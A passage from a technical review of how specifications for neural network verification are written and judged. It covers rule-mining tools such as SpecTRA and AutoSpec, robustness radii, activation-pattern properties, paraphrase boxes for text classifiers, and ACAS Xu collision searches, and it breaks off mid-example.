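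Their second example shows that an expert can easily make a mistake even when the semantics are exact. The network estimates how many rows a database query will return. Suppose n rows have a year before 2015 and m have a year before 2020. One of the rules covers a query for rows with a year before 2020 but not before 2015, and requires an estimate between n and m. The true count is m − n. If n is 900 and m is 1,000, the correct answer is 100, but the rule requires at least 900, so a perfect network would fail. The explanation beneath the formula suggests that He and colleagues meant a query for all rows before some cutoff year between 2015 and 2020, for which the limits are correct.

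By 2024 the benchmark had grown to six applications, including Pensieve and Aurora, and its developers had become more cautious. In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues write that the specifications are "subjective to our understanding of the applications" and that many are "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". They say that how to design good specifications for such networks is an open question, and that a violation in their retrained networks does not imply that the original system is unsafe.

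The two statements differ because the applications do. A scheduler must never start a job whose input does not exist yet, and an index must find the record. But a video player can drop to the worst quality for one chunk on a good connection without breaking a strict requirement. Lin and colleagues took some of their rules from earlier verification work, including work by Eliyahu and colleagues, so one team's choice of constants can end up in a benchmark that many teams use.

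### How SpecTRA builds rules from older algorithms

Chaudhary and colleagues, who built SpecTRA to replace hand-written rules, also measured the hand-written ones. For video streaming, they used two older algorithms as references, one that chooses the bitrate from the state of the buffer and one, called model predictive control (MPC), that plans several chunks ahead. For internet congestion control, the references were BBR and Cubic, two widely used algorithms.

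For video, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run both reference algorithms on recorded network conditions and log each decision, together with the buffer level and the last three download times.
2. Cut the range of each of these four quantities into 100 equal parts, which divides the input space into 100 million cells.
3. Keep the cells in which each algorithm made enough decisions.
4. In each of these cells, collect all the bitrates that either algorithm chose. Discard the cell if they chose all six, since it then excludes nothing.
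5. For every possible set of one to five bitrates, take the cells whose choices fall within that set and group neighbouring cells with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions.
6. Draw the smallest box around each group. The rule for that box permits only the bitrates that the algorithms chose inside the group.

This takes less than 30 seconds and produces 30 rules for Pensieve. The same method gives a single rule for Aurora.

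To compare the rules with the hand-written ones, Chaudhary and colleagues used two measures from data mining. Let D be a list of recorded inputs and outputs, and call a record covered if its input lies in the region of at least one rule. Then

support = (number of covered records) / (number of records in D)

confidence = (number of covered records that satisfy every rule that applies to them) / (number of covered records).

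Support is the share of records to which the rules apply, and confidence is the share of those records in which the recorded behaviour agrees with the rules. If the rules apply to 50 of 1,000 records and the behaviour agrees with them in 40 of those, support is 0.05 and confidence is 0.8.

### Zero support, and whose inputs count

The VNN-COMP 2023 properties for video streaming and congestion control had a support of zero, meaning that none of the reference algorithms' recorded decisions (about 100,000 for video and 170,000 for congestion control) fell inside any of the properties' regions. SpecTRA's developers do not explain this result, but regions that are narrow in many inputs at once would produce it. Three of the four developers had also worked on NN4SysBench, so the criticism comes largely from insiders.

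The rules of Eliyahu and colleagues did slightly better. The table gives the results on test data, with "hand-written" standing for those rules.

| Whose decisions | Support, SpecTRA | Confidence, SpecTRA | Support, hand-written | Confidence, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| MPC | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Pensieve, small | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
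| Pensieve, medium | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Pensieve, big | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| BBR | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Cubic | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Aurora, small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Aurora, medium | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Aurora, original | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The large gap in the top row, 0.96 against 0.01, is for situations that the buffer-based algorithm got into. A verifier's user wants to know about the situations that the network will get into, which differ even on the same connection because each choice of bitrate affects the next download time and buffer level. For the three Pensieve networks, SpecTRA's rules have an average support of 0.20 and the hand-written rules 0.19. On the small network, the hand-written rules cover almost twice as many decisions as SpecTRA's. By this measure, neither set covers more than about a quarter of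 any Pensieve network's decisions.

The same limitation applies to the figure of zero for VNN-COMP, which Chaudhary and colleagues report only for the reference algorithms. The networks' own inputs might have given a different figure.

The confidence of the hand-written rules needs a further caveat, because most of these rules require the network to "eventually" do the right thing, and a single recorded decision cannot break such a rule. To make a comparison possible, Chaudhary and colleagues converted them into rules that every decision must obey. A congestion controller that holds its rate for a moment before raising it satisfies the original rule but breaks the converted one, which may be why BBR and Cubic score only 0.38 and 0.42. The conversion changes what a rule requires of the output but not the region where it applies, so this caveat applies less to the low support figures.

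### High support from a weak rule

Support also doesn't measure how tightly a rule restricts the network's output. The paper prints all 30 Pensieve rules in full, and all 30 boxes lie inside the largest one, which covers buffers of 4 to 14.8 seconds and recent download times of 0.2 to 11.8 seconds. The whole set therefore has the same support as that one box, whose rule forbids only the highest of the six bitrates. Narrower rules add restrictions in parts of the box. None of the 30 applies when the buffer holds more than 14.8 seconds of video, although it can hold 60. The Pensieve networks probably keep more video in reserve than the buffer-based algorithm does, which would explain why the rules cover so few of their decisions.

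All 30 rules permit 750 kilobits per second, so a network that ignored its inputs and always chose that bitrate would satisfy all of them. But no network that always chooses the same bitrate can satisfy both hand-written Pensieve rules, because one requires a bitrate above the lowest when chunks arrive quickly and the other requires the lowest when they arrive slowly.

SpecTRA's single rule for Aurora is weaker still, because it requires only that the sending rate change, up or down, and so allows Aurora's fault of slowing down on a perfect connection. It is also far too strong, because it covers nearly everything the networks did and so almost never allows a steady rate. All three Aurora networks have a confidence of 1.00, even though the retrained medium network earned less than half the reward of the original in the developers' own tests.

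Yet no sensible controller can satisfy the rule throughout its region. The network is a continuous function and the region is a single box, so if the output is positive at one point and negative at another, it must be exactly zero somewhere between them. Zero means no change, which the rule forbids. Only a network that always speeds up or always slows down in this region could satisfy the rule, and the region includes both perfect connections and ones that lose most of their packets. The problem does not show up in the recorded data because a network almost never outputs exactly zero. The verifier α,β-CROWN timed out on all three networks.

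The Pensieve rules produced more useful results. α,β-CROWN found violations of 20 of the 30 rules in the small network, 22 in the medium one and 28 in the big one, although the networks had obeyed the rules in 97 to 99 per cent of the test records that the rules covered. In one counterexample, the buffer holds a single chunk, the last download was slow, and the network selects the highest bitrate. The buffer-based algorithm would select the lowest, which almost anyone would consider the right choice.

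Other counterexamples may describe situations that cannot occur. Pensieve receives both the download time and the throughput of each past chunk, and a chunk that took long to download cannot have had a high throughput unless it was large. SpecTRA's rules restrict the download times and let the remaining inputs vary freely over their observed ranges, so the verifier may combine values that cannot occur together.

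### Rules learned from labelled data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) needs only a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs, whereas SpecTRA needs an older algorithm to imitate. AutoSpec trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data according to whether one input variable is above or below a threshold. Each split is chosen to make the outputs within each side as similar as possible. The conditions that lead to a final group, such as "x₁ at most 0.5, x₂ above 0.3", describe a box. If the outputs are categories, the rule for the box requires the most common category in the group. If they are numbers, it requires a value within one standard deviation of the group's average.

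They tested it against hand-written rules on one task, predicting the throughput of a mobile base station from its last four values. The rule writers divided throughput into ten levels and assumed that trends continue. For example, after levels 0, 2, 4 and 6 the next should be 8, and after four equal values it should stay the same. These "human" rules appear to be the authors' own, since examples of them appear in the appendix as "our specifications", so the comparison does not involve independent experts.

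Jin and colleagues count a test point as a true positive (TP) if the rules cover it and agree with it, a false positive (FP) if the rules cover it but disagree with it, and a false negative (FN) if the rules do not cover it. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the same idea as confidence. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The first three columns below show their counts, recalculated as shares of all 791,904 test points.

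| Rules | Covered, agree | Covered, disagree | Not covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 37.2% | 4.3% | 58.5% | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Plain grid | 77.3% | 22.3% | 0.4% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| Clustering | 69.6% | 30.3% | 0.1% | 69.6% | 99.8% | 82.1% |
| AutoSpec | 71.9% | 28.1% | 0.02% | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |

The human rules leave more than half of the data uncovered, which supports the complaint that experts write too few rules. Four values on a ten-level scale can form 10,000 histories, of which 430 rise at every step, fall at every step or stay equal throughout. If the rules include only these 430, they cover 4.3 per cent of the possible histories but 41.5 per cent of the test data, because real throughput is often stable.

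AutoSpec has a much better F1 score than the human-written rules, but a plain grid has the best score. The grid divides each input into ten equal parts without using the outputs. It is impractical with many inputs, and on a task with 78 inputs it had not finished after six hours.

The F1 score also does not show the difference that matters most for verification. A classifier that is wrong on some points is still useful, but a network must always meet its specification. A network that predicted every recorded value perfectly would break AutoSpec's rules on 28 per cent of the test points and the human rules on 4 per cent. AutoSpec's rules cover about 463,000 more points than the human rules, agreeing with the data on 275,000 more points and disagreeing on 188,000 more.

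The published procedure allows only outputs within one standard deviation of the average for each box, so it almost inevitably excludes some of the data used to set that range. If the outputs in a box roughly follow a bell curve, only about 68 per cent fall within the range and nearly a third are excluded. A wider range would fix this but would be a weaker requirement on the network.

### A certificate that a wrong rule can pass

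Jin and colleagues also certify each rule's accuracy statistically. They define accuracy as one minus the share of all data points that lie in the rule's region and contradict it, so points outside the region count as correct. A rule that covers 100 of 50,000 points and is wrong about all of them would have an accuracy of 1 − 100/50,000, or 99.8 per cent.

The certificate then subtracts a margin for chance, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average over N independent samples is likely to differ from the true average:

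margin = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

With N = 50,000 and a permitted failure probability δ of 5 per cent, the margin is 0.55 percentage points, so the method certifies the entirely wrong rule as at least 99.2 per cent accurate.

Jin and colleagues' own results show this weakness. In a task that requires choosing the right radio beam from 4,096 inputs, AutoSpec's rules contradicted 57 per cent of the test points, yet every rule passed the test the researchers use to confirm their certificates. Recall was also 100 per cent, because only uncovered points can lower it once the rules get any point right.

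The bound also assumes that someone fixed the rule before looking at the data, but AutoSpec derives its rules from the same data it uses to certify them. A sound version would use fresh data and count only the points inside the region. With 100 such points, the margin grows from 0.55 to 12 percentage points. If each rule covered 100 fresh points, certifying 1,000 rules at once with the same overall risk would require a margin of 22 percentage points. Such guarantees are still worth having, but they require far more data for each rule.

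### Rare inputs can matter most

An important rule can have low support, because every record counts equally. A rule about a dangerous situation that arises once in 100,000 decisions has a support of 0.00001. Property 4 of ACAS Xu, for example, concerns an aircraft that is seconds away from running into a slower one ahead. Flight records would contain almost no such encounters, but engineers would be wrong to drop the rule for that reason. Testing on recorded data already covers common situations fairly well, so a proof adds most where records are scarce.

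The objection applies to some hand-written rules better than others. Aurora's two rules about heavy loss describe an emergency in which at least half of all packets are lost, so one would expect few inputs in use to fall under them. But the two rules about excellent conditions describe what should be an ordinary good connection. If connections that any engineer would call good nearly always fall outside the region these rules cover, the region is too narrow, and a proof for it gives no assurance about good connections in general.

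Agreement with records can also mislead. Engineers adopt a neural network because they hope it will make better decisions than the old algorithm, but a rule derived from the old algorithm may forbid those decisions. Even the old algorithms broke the rules derived from them, MPC in 13 per cent of the test decisions that SpecTRA's rules covered and Cubic in 21 per cent. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this and describe their rules as guidance, not strict requirements. AutoSpec's developers also acknowledge that a biased or outdated dataset leads to biased or outdated rules.

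Neither support nor confidence can therefore show by itself that a specification is good. Low support is informative when a rule is supposed to describe normal operation, and low confidence is informative when the recorded decisions were good. Someone who knows the application has to judge whether these conditions hold, which is work that automation was meant to save.

### Rules that apply everywhere

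Another way to raise coverage is to write rules that are not limited to a narrow region of inputs. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for checking "point properties" around fixed inputs. The rules of Eliyahu and colleagues cover ranges, so the label fits them only loosely, but the same complaint about coverage applies. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues instead compare two runs of the same network. For instance, if the measured throughput rises and nothing else changes, Pensieve should not switch to a much lower bitrate. An expert supplies only the input, the expected direction and a tolerance, and the rule then applies to every possible starting point.

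The diffRL tool places two copies of the network side by side and lists every pair of choices that would break the rule, such as the highest bitrate before the rise in throughput and the lowest one after it. It then uses a verifier to check whether any input leads to each pair. The rule holds if none of the pairs is possible. Pensieve has six forbidden pairs, so checking one rule takes six queries. The definition allows a drop of up to three levels, but the six pairs include drops of exactly three, so the queries are slightly stricter than the definition.

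Zangooei and colleagues checked the central 60, 80 and 100 per cent of each input's range, with a limit of ten minutes per query. The verifiers settled most queries at 60 and 80 per cent and ran out of time more often at 100. Because nineteen of Pensieve's inputs can vary in this experiment, the 60 per cent level covers only 0.6¹⁹ of the total input volume, or about 0.006 per cent, and the 80 per cent level covers 1.4 per cent. The 60 per cent level also leaves out the lowest fifth of every range, including the nearly empty buffers that are the reason for one of their own rules. Both volume and the percentages are crude measures of coverage, since most of the input space may never occur in use.

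The checks still found faults that a list of selected situations would probably have missed. Some fully trained versions of Pensieve could choose a much lower bitrate when throughput was higher, and further training sometimes broke a rule that an earlier version had satisfied. In a network that divides radio capacity among groups of users, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 units. This happened when there was hardly any traffic, which few engineers would have chosen to test.

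Such rules cover more inputs because they require only that two outputs be consistent, without specifying the right bitrate for any input. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network with a constant output would pass, and they recommend the rules as a check on networks that already perform well. Using these rules together with the two hand-written Pensieve rules, which no constant network can satisfy, would exclude more bad controllers than using either set alone.

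### Language models as authors

Language models could write rules far more cheaply than experts, but those rules may copy the faults of the system they are supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 short C programs, 903 of them faulty. They gave three models the task description and the program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A good specification should make the verifier reject a faulty program.

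Each model caught only about a quarter of the faulty programs with a specification that was faithful to the task. Many of the other specifications had syntax errors or stated the wrong requirement. The most dangerous were those that the faulty program passed, which made up between 4 and 9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. More than half of these described the program's mistake as the intended behaviour, and the rest were too weak to expose it. Letting the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's response raised the share of good ones from 25 to 29 per cent overall, but the strongest model, GPT-5.5, improved at first and then got worse with further revisions.

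The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and their automatic method for judging specifications agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain. C programs also differ from neural networks, because nobody can tell what a network does by reading its weights. But a language model or a person shown a network's recorded decisions could still write a specification that repeats the network's mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that a successful proof is not evidence of a good specification, because specifications that repeat the system's mistakes are the easiest to prove.

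## Do small-perturbation properties match real disturbances?

Experts could write rules for aircraft and video players because each input had a meaning, such as a distance or a buffer level, but a single pixel has no such meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Xie, Kersting and Neider, gives the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears ahead. Stating this rule over pixels would be very hard because it would mean describing every stop sign at every position, angle and colour. People who verify image classifiers therefore usually rely on local robustness, which requires the classification of a known image to stay the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small limit. The main choice left to them is the size of that limit.

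### How people choose the radius

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each value stay the same or move one step up or down. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values. The box around it therefore contains up to 3³⁰⁷² storable images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, which would all look the same to a person.

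The box still excludes most of the changes that occur in camera images. A passing cloud that lowers every pixel value by a tenth of the full range changes each one by about 25 steps. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can change values along the edge of an object by a hundred steps or more.

In the 2026 competition, the ViT benchmark uses a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and its proposers had trained the two networks to resist changes of 2/255 and 1/255. The traffic-sign benchmark uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps. The benchmark for VGGNet16, a large image classifier, allows changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, with the pixels chosen using a random seed. In the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, none of these proposers derives the radius from camera or weather measurements.

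Researchers sometimes choose the perturbation size according to what the verifier can prove. For one experiment on text, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, picked a radius of 0.005, a deliberate extreme, because it was small enough for most proofs to succeed.

A larger radius also has a price. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark includes four CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kaulen trained for two different radii:

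| Radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

The networks for the larger radius, 8/255, are 26 to 28 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs, although that radius is only 3 per cent of the brightness range.

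### Do new images fall inside the boxes?

A network in use receives new images, and a proof about a box helps only with those that fall inside it. Geng and colleagues compared every two images of the same digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every digit, even the two closest images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in VNN-COMP 2021. Boxes of that radius around all the training images would therefore cover 0 per cent of the test images, even if a verifier proved every box.

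Larger boxes would not solve the problem. One test image of a 1 is 0.53 from its nearest training image, but the network classifies an altered image only 0.2 from that training image as an 8. Any box large enough to include the test image would also contain this counterexample, so the property would be false.

Part of the result comes from the distance measure. Shifting a black-and-white digit by one pixel changes at least one pixel from black to white, so the distance is 1, the largest possible, even though a reader still sees the same digit. No radius on this measure can separate the same digit written differently from another digit. The network may well classify the new images correctly, but the proofs don't apply to them.

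### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues propose describing a region of inputs by which ReLUs in the network are on or off. A ReLU is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. Images of the same digit tend to turn the same ReLUs on and off, even when their pixels differ a lot. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. The property requires the network to assign a particular class to every input that produces the pattern.

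Their smallest example is a network with six neurons that sorts 20 points on a plane into green and red:

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 green | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| 2 green | on | on | off | on | off | on |
| **Green pattern** | on | free | off | on | off | on |
| 7 red | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 red | off | on | off | off | on | off |
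| 1 red | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| **Red pattern** | free | on | off | off | on | free |

Each pattern includes only the neurons that are on for all points of that colour or off for all of them. No input can follow both patterns, because neuron 4 would have to be on and off at once. The verifier still has to prove that every point with the green pattern is classified as green, including points nobody has tried.

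The resulting regions can have shapes other than boxes. In the small network from the worked example, h₂ is on exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂, so its boundary is a diagonal line. Several of these boundaries together can follow the shape of a class more closely than a box can.

In a larger network, few neurons behave identically for every image of a class, so Geng and colleagues introduce a threshold δ. With δ = 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least 99 per cent of the class's training images, and off if it is on for at most 1 per cent. A lower δ adds more neurons to the pattern, which makes the property easier to prove but reduces the number of images it covers. The pattern for the digit 1 covers 1,124 of that digit's 1,135 test images at δ = 1, 959 at 0.99, 456 at 0.95 and 126 at 0.9. At δ = 1 the patterns are too loose, and some inputs match the patterns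 of two digits at once. At 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that every possible input matching the pattern for 1 is classified as 1.

This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 84 per cent coverage. The figure applies only to the digit 1, and 959 images are less than a tenth of the test set. The patterns for the other digits cover 71 to 82 per cent of their test images, but the paper reports a proof with no limit on distance only for the digit 1. On CIFAR-10 the method needed a box as well as a pattern. With a box of radius 0.12 (about 31 brightness steps), Marabou verified three of seven images, each against a single wrong class.

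*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a follow-up by Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), looks for patterns that constrain as few neurons as possible. They remove the constraint on one neuron at a time and leave it off if Marabou can still prove the property. Their example is a head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, where they map the positions for which the advice is a weak left turn. Boxes around three chosen points cover 4 per cent of that area. A pattern common to the three points covers 11 per cent, a pattern from all the data in the area covers 26 per cent, and the reduced version of that last pattern covers 32 per cent. For VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, verification was impractical, so they could only estimate which neurons matter.

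A pattern is a list of neurons, which means little to a person, and the 2024 paper leaves interpreting individual neurons to future work. The proof shows that the network gives the same answer to every input that matches the pattern, but it doesn't show that all those inputs look like a 1. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the regions they verify can contain "garbage" images as well as good ones. If the network had learned to recognise a 1 by a smudge in the training images, the pattern could include the neurons that respond to the smudge, and the proof would still succeed.

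The method therefore no longer assumes that nearby images belong together, but it does assume that the network groups images as people do, which is partly what a user wants to check. Each pattern is also specific to one set of weights, so engineers must extract a new one after retraining and cannot use the same pattern to test two different networks.

### Learned distortions and camera movements

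Other researchers keep the box but define it over variables other than pixels. In the dist_shift benchmark, the Marabou team models slanted handwriting by placing a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generative network takes an image and a short numerical code and returns a slanted version of the image. The verifier fixes the original image and lets the code vary within a small box around an average value for that image. The combined network has 792 inputs, eight more than the pixels in an MNIST image, so the code probably has eight numbers. A small change in the code can alter many pixels a great deal, which a small pixel box would not allow.

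The proof now depends on the generative network. If the network cannot produce a strong slant that occurs in real handwriting, the proof doesn't cover that slant. If it produces shapes that no one would write, a counterexample may be meaningless. Someone still has to choose a radius, and a distance in the code is harder to interpret than a change in brightness.

MetaRoom replaces the learned distortion with geometry. It uses dense three-dimensional scans of rooms to compute what a camera would see if it moved along one axis or turned about another. The classifier must still assign the object to the same one of 20 classes. The movements are measured in units that a robotics engineer would use, but they are tiny. The benchmark's description gives examples of 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, and 0.00025 degrees, which shifts the view of a wall ten metres away by about 0.04 millimetres.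 A robot driving across a floor shakes its camera far more than this.

The proposers then turn the movement back into pixels by taking the lowest and highest levels that each pixel value reaches during the movement. The verifier receives the box that these ranges form. The camera could move in only one way, but the box has 5,376 independent dimensions. It includes every view the camera would have, so a proof is valid for the whole movement. It also includes pictures in which one pixel looks as it would from the left end of the movement and its neighbour as it would from the right end. No camera position produces such a picture, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real view. The proof assumes that the scan is accurate and that nothing else in the room changes, including the light.

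### Boxes around paraphrases

Text poses a further problem because a slightly altered sentence vector usually doesn't correspond to any sentence. The safeNLP benchmark represents each sentence as a vector of 30 numbers, called an embedding, computed by a language model. Its developers, Casadio and colleagues, compared fixed-size cubes around each sentence with boxes drawn around the sentence and several automatic rewordings of it, using the benchmark's medical questions and its questions about whether a chatbot is a robot. They then generated many rewordings and counted how many fell inside any of the regions.

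| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around rewordings | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

All these results are for networks without robust training. The proofs in the first row come from the verifier ERAN and the others from Marabou, which is more precise. The smallest cubes are easy to prove but contain almost no rewordings, with only 10 of 11,209 falling inside those around the medical questions. Boxes around rewordings are easier to prove than cubes of radius 0.05 and contain at least as many rewordings. Training the networks to resist attacks inside such boxes raised the share proved to 45 per cent for robot questions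 and 82 per cent for medical ones.

The columns for rewordings count every region, whether or not a verifier proved it. The rewordings are also variants of the sentences at the centre of the regions, so the table doesn't show how many entirely new questions would be covered. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the boxes that Marabou had proved, 73.5 per cent of the total, and found 70.6 per cent of the medical rewordings inside them. The boxes appear to have been drawn around these same rewordings, in which case the two percentages have to be close. The researchers also note that some medical questions fall outside all their verified boxes.

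They also checked whether the boxes contain sentences with another meaning. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions (0.09 per cent) and none of the 989 medical boxes did. One such sentence was "You a chump". They conclude that the problem exists but is not severe.

The 0.09 per cent is probably too low. The count of 3 seems to include only proved boxes, since it changes with the network, and only about 740 of the 3,400 boxes were proved in that experiment, which makes the rate 0.4 per cent. More importantly, the test covers only variants of sentences that the dataset labels as off-topic, but some of the rewordings used to draw the boxes had themselves changed meaning. Many were written by Vicuna, an early open chatbot, which turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!", for example. Two people judged 50 of its rewordings of robot questions. One found that 20 per cent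 no longer fitted their label and the other found 24 per cent, though they often disagreed about which ones. Each box surrounds about four such rewordings. If the sample is typical and the errors are spread evenly, more than half of the boxes contain at least one sentence that doesn't ask about robots.

Casadio and colleagues added a filter that discards rewordings whose embeddings are too far from the original. With the embedding model that worked best, the filter removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. They did not have people check whether it had removed the right ones.

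SafeNLP thus assumes that automatic rewording preserves meaning and that the embedding places sentences with similar meanings close together. Mistakes matter less in its developers' intended use, a small verified filter in front of a chatbot. If the filter mistakes an insult for a question about whether the chatbot is a machine, the chatbot discloses that it is one when nobody asked. Missing a real question would be worse, and a proof rules this out only for questions inside the verified boxes.

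### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues suggest letting another network define the concept. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a separate network trained only to detect stop signs. The property becomes

for all images x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

A verifier can check this by treating the two networks as one larger computation. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou and tested it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits. They recommend training g on different data than f, preferably with a different design, so that the two don't make the same mistakes. They also imagine public collections of such networks, or a regulator that supplies a reference network for everyone.

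This property covers any position, angle or colour of sign that g recognises, which no pixel box does, but the user has to trust g. If both networks fail to recognise a stop sign covered in snow, the property holds for that image because its precondition is false. If g classifies random noise as a sign and f does not brake, the verifier reports a violation that is irrelevant to driving. Such cases are likely, because the verifier searches all possible images and g is as vulnerable to odd inputs as any other network. Xie and colleagues point out that counterexamples unlike any real data have little value, and suggest using a further network to recognise realistic inputs, which the user would also have to trust.

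The competition's cGAN benchmark already works similarly. A second network estimates the vehicle's distance in each generated picture, so a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and the picture could still be wrong.

### Comparing any two inputs

Local robustness needs a reference image with a known label. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) removes this need by comparing two arbitrary inputs, as the symbolic rules for Pensieve do. Robustness cannot simply be extended to all inputs, though. If any two images within 1/255 of each other had to receive the same class, every image would have to receive the same class, because one can turn any image into any other in at most 255 such steps.

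Boetius and Leue describe two ways around this. The first limits the scores instead of the class, so that if two inputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, no score may differ by more than ε. The second gives the network an extra output that means "not robust here", and requires two nearby inputs to receive the same class unless the network flags one of them. To check such a property with an existing verifier, they build a small network that generates every permitted pair, pass the pair through two copies of the classifier, and add another small network that tests the results. The added networks need no training because they compute the conditions exactly.

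A user could use the limit on scores to check each new image without running the verifier again. If the highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, no change of up to δ can alter the answer, because the highest score can fall by at most ε and another can rise by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would guarantee that the answer stays the same, but scores of 0.55 and 0.45 would not.

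One drawback is that the property must hold for every image, including pure noise, so a network could fail it because of inputs that never occur. Like the symbolic rules for Pensieve, the property also lets a constant network pass. Finally, δ is still a small change to pixels, so the guarantee covers no more of the effects of weather or movement than the local version does.

### The case for small perturbations

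Each of these alternatives relies on a generative network, a room scan or a chatbot's paraphrases, all of which are hard to check. A pixel box relies only on the label of one image and the belief, which hardly anyone disputes, that an invisible change to the image should not affect the label. Two research groups can run different verifiers on exactly the same property and compare the results. Geng and colleagues (2024) consider such properties too restrictive but still call them a "fair and effective testbed" for robustness.

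The properties also directly match one real threat, an attacker who can alter an image file. The attacker may look for a combination of small changes that fools the network, and a proof shows that no combination within the radius will. A network that faces such attackers must satisfy the property to be reliable on that image, but satisfying it does not guarantee reliability.

The argument is weaker for natural disturbances. A violation shows that at least one harmful image exists among some 10¹⁴⁶⁶, but ordinary sensor noise might never produce it, so a network can fail the property and still work well in practice. Conversely, a proof at 8/255 does not cover fog or glare, because those images lie outside the box. Experiments on foggy images would be needed to show whether networks with such proofs also handle fog better. The CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for 8/255 misclassify more than 40 per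 cent of unaltered photographs, so a user who worries more about weather than attackers might be better off with the ones trained for 2/255, even though their guarantee covers smaller changes.

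## Does satisfying the properties make the system safe?

A network can satisfy a rule about single advisories at every moment and still steer an aircraft into danger. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead of an aircraft that carries ACAS Xu. Turning either left or right would avoid it, and a rule that forbids only "clear of conflict" allows both. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second. If the network switches between strong left and strong right every second, each advisory satisfies the rule, but the heading never moves more than 3 degrees from where it began, and the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder.

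### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions when they control an aircraft over a whole encounter. They made assumptions that favour the system, namely that the sensors are perfect, the controlled aircraft follows every advisory immediately and turns at exactly the stated rate, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system has to cope with worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

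An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range. It is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude at one of the checks, which take place once a second. Bak and Tran searched backwards from these unsafe states:

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
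2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. The result is exact, because the equations of motion are linear while the turn rate stays constant.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep the states for which a network would have given the advisory in question.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

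If every search runs out of states before reaching a starting position, no permitted encounter can end in a collision. If a search does reach one, the rounded system has a collision. Bak and Tran replayed each such encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

Rounding means the networks receive only grid points, so the search can run them on every point instead of computing bounds on their outputs. The method therefore works for networks of any size, provided they have few inputs.

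The search found collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred in the original networks.

### A turn that causes the collision

In one encounter, the two aircraft start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour) and the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour). For the first seven seconds, the advice is "clear of conflict", which is correct. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned.

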